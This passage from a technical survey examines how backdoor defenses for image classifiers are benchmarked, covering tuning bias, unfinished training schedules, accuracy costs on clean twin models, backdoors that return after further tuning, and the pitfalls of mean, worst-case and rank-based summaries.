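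A defense's default settings come from the datasets and networks its inventors used, so comparing defenses at their defaults partly measures how closely the benchmark resembles those experiments. A new method also tends to be freshly tuned, while its competitors keep settings from years earlier. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing defaults with defaults or giving every defense the same tuning effort.

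One setting can decide the outcome. Wu and colleagues varied ABL's loss threshold, normally 0.5, against a version of Input-aware whose triggers may cover more of the picture than in the main benchmark. The undefended ASR was 95.58%, and the results after ABL, in percent, were:

| Loss threshold | ASR after ABL | C-Acc after ABL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 87.96 |
| 0.5 | 99.83 | 34.55 |
| 0.9 | 100.00 | 10.19 |
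| 1.3 | 99.88 | 15.27 |
| 1.7 | 0.00 | 82.02 |

ANP left an ASR of 2.46% on the same model at its usual setting, so it beats ABL by 97 points when ABL uses its default threshold and loses by 2 points when ABL uses a threshold of 0.1. These are single runs of an unstable defense, but the same two thresholds also gave the only low ASRs when the triggers were slightly smaller. With the benchmark's standard triggers, none of the five thresholds worked well.

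The evidence for fine-tuning is firmer. Xu and colleagues trained 14 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, poisoned with BadNets at a 5% rate, and ran fine-tuning and fine-pruning on each at several strengths. They counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less:

| Defense and setting | Backdoors removed | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
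| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |
| Fine-pruning, 20% pruned | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
| Fine-pruning, 30% pruned | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |
| Fine-pruning, 40% pruned | 14 of 14 | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning is useless at the lowest learning rate and ties with fine-pruning at the highest. The highest rate lowers clean accuracy by about 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 for pruning 30%. A difference in learning rate alone could produce the kind of disagreement about fine-tuning seen between BackdoorBench and the feature-shift experiments.

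The amount of clean data the defender has also affects results. On models without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 removed the backdoor in none of ten attempts with 1% of the data and in all ten with the full set.

Whichever policy a benchmark follows, tuning should use only information a defender could have. A defender can measure clean accuracy, but measuring ASR requires the trigger. BackdoorBench breaks this rule for ANP. Its code tries a range of pruning thresholds and selects the one with the lowest ASR on the test set among those that limit the loss of clean accuracy to a tenth.

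Choosing the threshold using the test ASR could have favored ANP, which came first or second at every rate. Xu and colleagues checked this by pruning as much as the accuracy limit allowed, without using the ASR. On poisoned models, the two rules picked the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, and ANP removed equally many backdoors under both for each of nine attacks. ANP's good results at a 10% rate therefore don't seem to depend on using the test ASR. Most of these checks were at 10%, so its weaker results at low rates might still depend on it.

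### Models that never finished training

Training usually ends with a phase of small weight updates, which typically adds a few points of accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks skip this phase: WaNet, Input-aware and BPP (which slightly coarsens a picture's colors). The original code for these attacks trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs and first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. BackdoorBench kept that schedule but shortened training to 100 epochs, so training stops before the lower rate takes effect.

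The WaNet models therefore start at about 90.1% clean accuracy, while the same attack with a normal schedule gives 92.7%. Fine-tuning then raises the accuracy of the WaNet models by about 3 points, mostly because it finishes their training. A reader of the leaderboard would mistake this gain for an effect of removing the backdoor.

Fine-tuning and NAD bring PreAct-ResNet18 models to roughly the same accuracy, however far below it they started. Across eleven attacks on the public leaderboard at a 10% poisoning rate, accuracy spans 31.0 points without a defense and 3.5 points after fine-tuning. The accuracy loss reported for the defense therefore depends heavily on how accurate the attacked model was before the defense was applied.

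### Running the defense on a never-poisoned twin

To measure what a defense does to any model, Xu and colleagues train a twin with the same settings and seed but without the poison, and run the identical defense on it. They name the twin's loss after the tare, the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts:

tare = twin's clean accuracy before the defense − twin's clean accuracy after it.

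BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins contain up to ten poisoned images, and a twin counts only if its ASR is below 5%. Repeating part of the experiment with no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

These are the drops in clean accuracy, in points, for BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, averaged over the seeds in which the defense removed the backdoor. A negative number is a gain. SAU, like I-BAU, unlearns adversarial patterns.

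| Defense | Reported cost on the poisoned model | Cost on the twin (tare) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +1.01 | +0.13 |
| NAD | +2.10 | +0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | +1.05 |
| NC | +1.53 | +1.31 |
| ANP | +6.50 | +2.49 |
| SAU | +1.39 | +2.70 |
| I-BAU | +3.85 | +5.70 |
| ABL | +9.4 | +33.2 |

Every defense except ABL lowered the accuracy of models with no backdoor by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. ABL ruined all eleven of these models, as expected, because it always unlearns 500 images, and nearly all of them are clean here. ANP's figure is lower than a real defender would see, because its pruning threshold was chosen to give the lowest ASR. On a model with no backdoor, that choice depends largely on noise and often prunes very little. When the threshold is chosen without using ASR, ANP lowers accuracy by 6.44 points, more than I-BAU does.

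The poisoned models start 2.06 points below their twins, and the experiment can't show how much of the accuracy loss left after subtracting the tare comes from removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore publish both the loss and the tare without correcting either.

The two columns do answer different questions for a defender. If a model has probability p of containing a backdoor, the expected cost of defending it is

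(1 − p) · tare + p · reported cost.

Fine-pruning appears to lose less accuracy than fine-tuning on a model known to be poisoned (−0.22 against +1.01) and more on a clean one (+1.05 against +0.13). The expected losses are equal when the probability of poisoning is about 0.43, so fine-tuning has the lower expected loss for someone who thinks a downloaded model is probably clean. Seven of 28 pairs of defenses switch order between poisoned and clean models, and four of those switches are statistically solid. This is weak support for a general rule, because none of the solid switches was for WaNet or Blended, and Xu and colleagues ran this test after their planned one failed.

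### Swapping the schedules

WaNet and BadNets differ in more than their training schedules, so the low starting accuracy might belong to the attack. To find out, Xu and colleagues gave WaNet the normal schedule and BadNets the one that never slows down, and changed nothing else. The last column averages the tares of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD over eleven seeds:

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defense | Mean tare |
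|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as shipped | never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet, swapped | falls | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets, as shipped | falls | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets, swapped | never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule in 131 of 132 results. It flipped the same way for BPP and, with fine-tuning, on a VGG-19 network. In BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit, cutting a 200-epoch WaNet run to 100 epochs without adjusting its schedule left the twin at 82.83% accuracy, and fine-tuning appeared to add 6.10 points. With a suitable schedule, fine-tuning changed the twin's accuracy by 0.01 points.

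Two published defenses had relied on such gains. TSBD's paper reports a higher average accuracy after the defense than before it, and CGD's reports an improvement of 3.4% for WaNet. TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD by 2.43 on never-poisoned counterparts with the same unfinished training, but they lowered it by 2.59 and 0.41 points on normally trained counterparts. Xu and colleagues read 48 defense papers in full and found that only these two make a claim that clearly depends on the training schedule.

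### How far the accuracy baseline changes a ranking

Within one attack, every defense starts from the same poisoned model. Changing the accuracy baseline shifts every defense's accuracy drop by the same amount, so their ranking by accuracy drop stays the same. The baseline matters when comparing drops between attacks, averaging over attacks, or using a score that treats accuracy gains differently from drops.

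DER is such a score, because it clips gains in accuracy to zero. On the WaNet models as shipped, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised accuracy by 3.07 points on average, but DER scores them as if accuracy had not changed. Removing the clip would be worse, because it would add about 0.015 to their scores for finishing the training. Xu and colleagues instead suggest measuring accuracy loss relative to a normally trained clean model, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the attack.

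They recalculated the public leaderboard this way, with 93.65% as the clean accuracy. This is the result for CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate, averaged over the four attacks with results for all twelve defenses. (D-BR looks for poisoned pictures by how strongly image transformations change their features.)

| Defense | Original DER | Rank | DER from clean model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.9469 | 1 | 0.9312 | 1 |
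| ABL | 0.9026 | 2 | 0.8869 | 2 |
| I-BAU | 0.8862 | 3 | 0.8720 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.7425 | 4 | 0.7375 | 4 |
| NC | 0.7220 | 5 | 0.7070 | 7 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.7189 | 6 | 0.7093 | 6 |
| NAD | 0.7185 | 7 | 0.7122 | 5 |
| CLP | 0.5344 | 8 | 0.5188 | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 0.5070 | 9 | 0.4922 | 9 |
| D-BR | 0.5028 | 10 | 0.4872 | 10 |
| DBD | 0.4950 | 11 | 0.4794 | 12 |
| Activation clustering | 0.4945 | 12 | 0.4797 | 11 |

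The correction swaps NC and NAD, which rank on either side of fine-pruning, and also swaps the last two defenses. This reverses the order of four of the 66 pairs of defenses (Kendall's τ = 0.88), and the original scores in each of those four pairs were within 0.004 of each other. On CIFAR-100, with thirteen defenses, the correction changes no ranks at either 10% or 5% poisoning. Changing the dataset affects the ranking far more. By the original score, NC is fifth on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100.

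Retraining the poisoned model with another learning-rate schedule also changes how well the defenses remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 runs on normally trained models but in only 15 of 33 on models whose learning rate never fell. Ranked by DER, fine-tuning dropped from third of eight defenses to last. This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning works better on models that fit the clean images poorly, since the models whose learning rate never fell were less accurate.

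### When the attack has already failed

DER has another flaw, which appears when an attack fails, as BadNets does with 50 poisoned pictures. Even a perfect defense then scores about 0.5, the same as doing nothing, and if it lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points, it ranks behind doing nothing. Doing nothing is the better choice for that model, but the defender doesn't know that, and the score doesn't measure how the defense would handle a working backdoor.

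The seed alone can produce a milder version of this effect. The best possible DER was 0.994 on the strongest of the eleven WaNet models and 0.685 on the weakest. A mediocre defense tested on the strongest model can easily outscore an excellent one tested on the weakest, so DERs are comparable only when the defenses are tested on the same poisoned models, or at least on models with similar undefended ASRs.

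### Backdoors that return after more training

All these scores describe the model right after the defense. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the backdoor returns with further tuning. On CIFAR-10, they tuned each repaired model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which five were poisoned for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC.

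As a control, they gave a never-poisoned model the same tuning, and it barely learned the triggers. They also tried "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger and tunes the model on triggered pictures with correct labels. These are the mean ASRs over the four attacks on ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, from three seeds:

| Model | After the defense | Rank | After further tuning | Rank |
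|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST | 0.7% | 1 | 93.9% | 5 |
| ANP | 1.5% | 2 | 83.9% | 2 |
| BTI | 1.5% | 3 | 92.1% | 4 |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4 | 4.6% | 1 |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 5 | 98.3% | 6 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 6 | 87.3% | 3 |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | – | 2.2% | – |
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | – | 2.7% | – |

Feature shift tuning (FST), the clear winner in the same group's earlier comparison, falls from first to fifth after further tuning. The rankings before and after are practically unrelated (τ = −0.07). Most of the reshuffling doesn't matter in practice, though, because the original ASRs were all 3% or lower and five of the six defenses failed badly after the tuning. PAM's move to first place does matter. PAM also ranks first after further tuning at the other two poisoning rates, where ANP (at 10%) and FST (at 1%) had led before.

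Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimization (PAM), which builds on BTI, a defense that reconstructs approximate triggers and trains the model to ignore them. They argue that backdoors return because ordinary defenses stop too close to the original weights. The mixtures (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁ form a straight path from the backdoored weights W₀ to the repaired weights W₁. With ordinary defenses, the ASR tends to climb above 20% once the mixture is more than half backdoored, whereas after exact purification it stays low until the mixture is more than 80% backdoored. PAM therefore calculates each update at a point some distance back toward W₀, which pushes the repaired model farther from W₀.

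PAM had a tuning advantage in these tests. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues set the size of its backward step separately for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. The advantage was probably small, since against Blended any step from 0.5 to 0.9 kept the ASR below 3% after further tuning.

The poisoning rate also affects how readily a backdoor returns, at least after ANP. ANP cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.3% or less at all three poisoning rates, but after further tuning the ASR was 0.8% at a 1% poisoning rate, 54.9% at 5% and 77.0% at 10%. The three repairs would look equally good in a ranking by ASR right after the defense.

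An attacker still has to get the poisoned pictures into the later training data, which is plausible if the owner keeps tuning the model on scraped images. Min and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't change the repaired model but adds a faint extra pattern to each triggered picture, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 66 points on average. Patterns made for one defense worked less well on models repaired by another, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

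## Ways to summarize a defense over many conditions

In the CIFAR-100 tests of Abad and colleagues, any of five defenses can rank first, depending on how the results are summarized. Trap and Replace (TR) has the lowest mean ASR of the five, I-BAU has the lowest worst-case ASR, and Meta-Sift has the lowest ASR at a 0.5% poisoning rate. If the defender requires at least 60% clean accuracy, NAD ranks first, or PDB if the defender also expects very heavy poisoning. Benchmark designers therefore need to choose a summary before they see the results, and it has to account for lost clean accuracy.

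### Six summaries

Suppose a benchmark tests a defense under n conditions, and ASR_c is the ASR that the defense leaves under condition c.

| Summary | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ASR | Sum of ASR_c, divided by n | Expected ASR if every tested condition is equally likely |
| Worst-case ASR | Largest ASR_c | ASR if the attacker picks the most damaging tested condition |
| Mean rank | Rank all defenses under each condition, then average each defense's ranks | How a defense usually places among the others |
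| Share of conditions passed | Number of conditions with ASR_c below one threshold and C-Acc above another, divided by n | How often the result is both safe and usable |
| Undominated set | Every defense that no other defense matches or beats on both ASR and C-Acc, with a strict win on one | Which defenses remain reasonable choices before anyone decides how much accuracy is worth |
| Weighted mean ASR | Sum of w_c · ASR_c, where the weights w_c add up to 1 | Expected ASR if w_c is the probability that the attacker picks condition c |

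Unlike the other summaries, mean rank ignores the size of a win, so beating another defense by 0.1 points counts as much as beating it by 90. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls methods ordinal if they use only the order of the scores, and cardinal if they use the scores themselves.

Only the share passed, the undominated set and DER take clean accuracy into account, and DER works poorly when the attack is weak. Wu and colleagues also define the robust improvement rate, which replaces DER's fall in ASR with the rise in R-Acc, the share of triggered images classified correctly.

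### Five defenses at four poisoning rates

The next table summarizes the CIFAR-100 averages at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. Worst-case ASR is the highest of the four averages, and the ranks compare only these five defenses.

| Defense | Mean ASR | Worst-case ASR | Mean rank | Lowest C-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR | 20.1 | 26.7 | 1.50 | 48.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.3 | 26.2 | 3.25 | 38.2 |
| NAD | 27.7 | 33.2 | 3.25 | 61.8 |
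| PDB | 28.4 | 36.7 | 3.75 | 60.5 |
| Meta-Sift | 36.7 | 68.3 | 3.25 | 9.1 |

Ranking by ASR alone would be a mistake here. AIBD, which is not in the table, has a lower mean ASR (10.2%) and worst-case ASR (23.1%) than all five defenses that are, but its clean accuracy is about 3%. Mean rank has the same weakness, since it ties Meta-Sift with NAD even though Meta-Sift's models classify only about one in eight clean images correctly.

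If the defender requires at least 60% clean accuracy at every rate, only NAD and PDB remain of the five, and NAD is ahead on both mean and worst-case ASR. (Compatibility clustering and BadExpert also meet the requirement, but their mean ASRs are 74% and 82%.)

The share of conditions a defense passes depends heavily on the thresholds. With an ASR limit of 30% and a C-Acc minimum of 60%, NAD and PDB each pass at two of the four rates, and the other three defenses never pass. Raising the ASR limit to 35% gives NAD four passes and PDB three. Keeping the limit at 30% but lowering the C-Acc minimum to 50% puts TR first with three passes.

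TR and NAD are the undominated defenses among the five by mean ASR and mean C-Acc. TR beats I-BAU and Meta-Sift on both measures, and NAD beats PDB on both, though only by 0.8 points of ASR and 0.4 of C-Acc. Among all eleven defenses with complete results, the undominated set also includes AIBD, compatibility clustering and BadExpert, because each is extreme on one measure. An undominated defense can therefore be useless, so the set only helps shorten the list.

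In a weighted mean, the weights show how likely the defender thinks each condition is. PDB leaves a lower ASR than NAD only at the 20% poisoning rate. If the three lower rates are equally likely, PDB has the lower weighted mean when the probability of a 20% attack exceeds 36%. That is a high probability to assign to an attack that requires control of 10,000 of the 50,000 training images.

### Which of these gaps to trust

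At the two lower poisoning rates, each average covers up to 20 models, from five attacks on four networks. If a rerun changed one of those 20 from a successful defense with an ASR of 1% to a failed one with an ASR of 99%, the average for that poisoning rate would rise by 4.9 points and the mean over the four rates by 1.2.

One such change is enough to reverse I-BAU's 0.5-point lead over TR in worst-case ASR, or NAD's lead over PDB in mean ASR (0.8 points) or worst-case ASR (3.5 points). Such changes are plausible because ASR fluctuated strongly in the repeated runs for more than half of the defenses. We can't tell from these results which defense in either pair is better.

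TR leads I-BAU by 5.3 points in mean ASR, and it would take four or five such changes in the same direction to reverse that lead. The lead is better evidence, but neither defense keeps clean accuracy at 60%. Meta-Sift's rise to 68.3% is also far too large to come from one or two runs.

The averages at 5% and 20% also leave out Narcissus, a problem that more seeds wouldn't fix. NAD's mean ASR is 2.9 points lower than PDB's at the two lower rates but 1.4 points higher at the two higher ones. The higher rates, the missing attack, or both could explain this reversal, and we can't tell which from these averages.

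The worst-case column is also too optimistic, because it takes the maximum after averaging over attacks. NAD averages 33.2% at a 1% poisoning rate, but it nearly removed BadNets and Blended. If those two contribute almost nothing to the average, the other three attacks must average about 55%, and an attacker would choose one of those three. A worst-case score should take the maximum over individual attacks, and over networks too if the defender hasn't settled on one.

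### MADS measures consistency, not safety

Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score (MADS) to measure how much a defense's ASR varies between datasets. They take one experimental setting, such as one attack, network and poisoning rate, and run it on each dataset. For defense d and setting e, μ is the mean ASR over the datasets. MADS is the average distance from that mean:

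MADS_d = average over settings e and datasets i of | ASR_{d,e,i} − μ_{d,e} |.

A low MADS means that the ASR is similar on every dataset, even if it is high. A defense that leaves an ASR of 95% on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet has a MADS of 0. One that leaves 0%, 2% and 10% has a mean of 4% and distances from that mean of 4, 2 and 6 points, so its MADS is 4. The second defense is far better on every dataset but has the worse score. A model that gives every picture the same non-target label also gets a perfect 0, because its ASR is 0% on every dataset.

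Only TR, I-BAU and PDB had a MADS near zero, yet all three failed on ImageNet. I-BAU's clean accuracy there was between 1% and 2%, and TR's was between 12% and 15%. PDB did not finish, so its score can reflect only the two easier datasets. Abad and colleagues point out these failures themselves.

MADS measures variation between datasets, but the same formula works for poisoning rates. On the CIFAR-100 averages it gives 0.7 points for I-BAU, 3.3 for TR, 4.9 for NAD, 7.1 for PDB and 21.2 for Meta-Sift. I-BAU is the steadiest of the five, but its clean accuracy is only 39%. PDB looks unsteady partly because its ASR is lower, and therefore better, at the two high rates. Spread is useful next to the mean ASR and C-Acc, but it shouldn't decide a ranking.

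### The case for the worst case

The attacker chooses the trigger and, within limits, the poisoning rate. Many defenses have public code, so an attacker can test several triggers against a defense that is likely to be used and choose one that still works. Mean ASR is the expected success rate of an attacker who picks at random from the benchmark's list, and attackers have no reason to pick that way.

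The choice between mean and worst-case ASR matters a great deal in BackdoorBench's 2022 results for eight attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. ABL has the second-lowest mean ASR of seven defenses, at 11.4%, but its worst case is 90.2%. ANP's mean is 1.4% and its worst case is 4.8%. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 12 defenses against 14 attacks in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* and also found that defenses often fail on certain attacks.

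Average and worst-case results also differ in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a normally trained model. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did reasonably well on average, but each did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

When defenses are ranked by their worst case, a single noisy result can decide the ranking, and every defense looks worse as the benchmark includes more conditions. Suppose a defense's true ASR is 10% under every condition, and single runs vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected maximum is about 15% over four conditions and about 21% over forty. Averaging over seeds before taking the maximum limits this effect. Another option is to rerun the worst condition with new seeds and report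 only the new runs, which weren't selected for being bad.

Some attacks on the list are also implausible. Clean-label attacks at a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 leave a model that can't recognize the target class, and the owner would probably notice. Someone who slips pictures into a scraped dataset is unlikely to control 20% of it, although someone who trains and publishes the model could. A worst-case score over every tested condition may therefore penalize a defense for failing against an attack its users are unlikely to face.

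Worst-case scores also separate most current defenses poorly. In the BackdoorBench results just mentioned, the five defenses other than ANP and ABL all have worst-case scores between 96% and 100%, which gives little basis for choosing among them. Dai and colleagues' competitiveness ratio helps a little. It divides a defense's accuracy against each attack by the best accuracy any model achieves against that attack, so a defense is penalized less for failing against attacks that no model can stop. To compare NAD and PDB this way, we can take accuracy to be the share of triggered pictures that escape the target class and use the better of the two defenses as the reference. The lowest ratios are then 94.6% for NAD and 94.8% for PDB, so NAD no longer has the lead it had in worst-case ASR.

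These objections are reasons to take the worst case over a stated list of plausible attacks, with several seeds each, not to replace it with the mean. The result still covers only the attacks that were tested. The true worst case is often worse, since only about 58% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider an attacker who adapts to the defense.

### How a third defense can change the order of two others

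Mean rank is popular because it needs no common scale. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended a rank-based test, the Friedman test, for comparing several classifiers, and it became standard in machine learning. But a defense's mean rank depends on which other defenses are in the table. Here are invented ASRs for three defenses against five attacks:

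| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| Attacks 4 and 5 (each) | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean ASR | 8.6 | 10.4 | 22.0 |
| Mean rank, A and B only | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| Mean rank, all three | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Defense A has a better mean rank than defense B until defense C is added. C ranks last on the first three attacks, so the ranks of A and B don't change there. On the last two, C ranks between B and A, which pushes A from second to third. B now has the better mean rank, even though C is the worst of the three and the results for A and B, including their mean ASRs, are the same as before.

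In the CIFAR-100 results, the order of I-BAU and NAD by mean rank depends on which third defense is included. I-BAU has a lower ASR than NAD at two poisoning rates and a higher one at the other two, so when only these two are compared, their mean ranks tie at 1.5. Adding PDB puts NAD ahead, with a mean rank of 1.75 against 2.0 for I-BAU. Adding TR instead puts I-BAU ahead, with 2.25 against 2.5 for NAD.

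Large public benchmarks have the same problem. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied HELM MMLU, which scores language models on 57 school and professional subjects by accuracy, speed and other metrics. For world history, the paper ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and answer length, and Claude-3-Opus placed above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude-3-Opus. The paper found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

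Researchers can cause such a flip unintentionally. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes a researcher who compares a new method with an old one and includes several weaker variants of the new method. When the new method wins, the variants often rank between the two, so the old method falls far down the ranking. The new method isn't penalized in the same way when it loses, because the variants then rank below both methods. Each added variant therefore increases the new method's lead in mean rank. Backdoor papers that list their own ablations in the main table risk the same distortion.

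Comparing defenses two at a time avoids this, because a third defense can't affect the result. But the majority results can form a cycle. Across the eight BackdoorBench attacks at 10% poisoning, NC beats fine-tuning by 6 to 2, fine-tuning beats fine-pruning by 5 to 3, and fine-pruning beats NC by 5 to 3. No ranking can agree with all three results. Two of fine-pruning's wins over NC are by less than a point, so counting small gaps as ties would remove the cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

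Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, explains why no rule for combining rankings solves this. With three or more candidates, no method that handles every possible set of rankings can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, order any two candidates without regard to the others, and keep one voter from deciding everything. Gordienko and colleagues show that some kinds of regularity in the rankings remove the conflict, but a benchmark would have to check for them. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) points out that using the measured values instead of ranks is an easier way around the theorem. Backdoor benchmarks can do this because ASR has the same scale under every condition.

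To test whether one defense beats another, Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. With only eight attacks, a 6-to-2 result on the sign test has a p-value of 0.29 and a 7-to-1 result has 0.07, so a defense would have to win on all eight to meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

Running the same eight attacks at five poisoning rates gives 40 results, but they are not all independent. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that tasks in one benchmark often share data and design choices, so adding more of them may not stabilize the ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that combining different kinds of benchmark does help, because it averages out advantages specific to one setting, which repeated runs in that setting can't do. For backdoor defenses, adding a new kind of trigger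 is therefore more useful than testing BadNets at a sixth poisoning rate.

### Failed attacks, missing runs and collapsed models

Every defense looks good in conditions where the attack fails even without one. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, the average ASRs without a defense were 79.8% for BadNets, 89.8% for Blended and 68.1% for WaNet, but only 0.02% for AdvDoor and 0.99% for Narcissus. The mean without a defense is therefore 48% over all five attacks and 79% over the three that work.

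The obvious remedy is to include only conditions where the undefended ASR reaches a set minimum. Xu and colleagues use 90% for some of their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, that minimum would keep seven of BackdoorBench's eight attacks at a 10% poisoning rate and six at 5%, but only two at 1%, one at 0.5% and none at 0.1%. It would discard most conditions at the low rates, which are the most likely in practice. A minimum of 50% keeps seven attacks at 1% and five at 0.5%, so it suits a study of poisoning rates better. The minimum should be the same for every defense. The excluded conditions still belong in the full table, where they show how much the defense harms the model when there is little or no backdoor to remove.

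Missing results need different treatment depending on the reason:

- If a condition can't exist, such as a clean-label attack at 5% on CIFAR-100, it should be left out for every defense.
- If a defense can't run on a network, as ANP can't without batch-normalization layers, the table should mark it as not applicable, and comparisons should use only the networks that both defenses support.
- If a run crashes or exceeds its time limit, it is a failure of the defense at that computing budget. The owner of a finished model would be left with the undefended model, so its ASR is a fair replacement value.

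Leaving out crashed runs rewards defenses that crash on hard conditions. Many ImageNet runs in Abad and colleagues' tests timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 GB of memory. When it is unclear why a result is missing, the summary can give a range. If a defense has a mean ASR of 5% against four attacks and the fifth result is missing, its mean over all five is between 4% and 24%.

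Collapsed models produce meaningless ASRs. On ImageNet, ABL's clean accuracy was 0.1% or 0.2% at every poisoning rate, which is what a model gets by giving every picture the same one of 1,000 labels. Such a model has an ASR of 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise. ABL's ASR was 0.0% at the two lowest poisoning rates, 33.3% at 5% and 100.0% at 20%, but this increase is not evidence that the poisoning rate had an effect. NAD's models on ImageNet also had 0.1% accuracy, and their ASR averaged 50% even when no training data was poisoned.

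A collapsed model should therefore count as a failure whatever its ASR. When ABL destroyed 41 of 50 models that had essentially no poison, Xu and colleagues labeled the result as a record of failures instead of a loss of accuracy.

The minimum accuracy should be set relative to the accuracy of an undefended clean model with the same architecture. Without an attack, VGG-19 reaches 72.4% on CIFAR-100 and the vision transformer reaches 91.1%. A fixed minimum of 60% would let the transformer lose 31 points but VGG-19 only 12.

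### A format for reporting results

The basic table should cover one defense, dataset and network, with one row per trigger and one column per poisoning rate. Here is an example with invented numbers for CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the undefended ASR, the defended ASR with a 95% interval over five seeds, the clean accuracy, and the number of seeds that pass. A seed passes if its ASR is at most 15% and its clean accuracy is no more than ten points below a clean model's 76%.

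| Trigger | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97 → 5 ± 4; C-Acc 70; 5/5 | 99 → 4 ± 3; C-Acc 70; 5/5 | 100 → 2 ± 2; C-Acc 69; 5/5 |
| Warp | 9, attack failed | 62 → 12 ± 9; C-Acc 70; 4/5 | 94 → 31 ± 14; C-Acc 69; 1/5 |
| Clean-label | 71 → 48 ± 12; C-Acc 71; 0/5 | 83 → 60 ± 10; C-Acc 70; 0/5 | not possible |

Over the seven usable conditions, this defense has a mean ASR of 23%, a worst case of 60%, and 20 passes in 35 runs. The table also shows which conditions it fails under, so a defender who expects patches could use it, but one who worries about clean-label attacks should not.

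Each seed should cover the whole process, from poisoning the data to running the defense. If the standard deviation between seeds is 10 points, the 95% interval for the mean is about ±25 points for three seeds, ±12 for five and ±7 for eleven. The number of runs that pass matters most for all-or-nothing defenses such as NC.

A summary should also report an interval. Xu and colleagues bootstrap the rankings: they repeatedly draw seeds at random from the completed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ranking each time. If a defense ranks from second to fifth in 95% of the draws, its rank should appear in the table as "2–5".

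Abad and colleagues also ask for results on unpoisoned data and for running times, which only about 5% of the papers they surveyed report. They propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would include, so that researchers don't have to repeat months of computing.

Researchers should record the main summary, with its thresholds, weights and list of attacks, before the experiments start. Otherwise, they could choose a summary after seeing which defenses it favors. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) shows how much this choice can matter: on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the human baseline rises by up to 13 places depending on how the scores are combined.

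A sensible default for a security benchmark is to exclude defenses that lose too much accuracy and rank the rest by worst-case ASR, averaged over seeds, within a stated poisoning budget. If the worst cases of two defenses differ by less than the seed-to-seed variation, the benchmark can rank them by mean ASR. If their means are also that close, it should report a tie. Under this rule, NAD and PDB would tie for first place on CIFAR-100.
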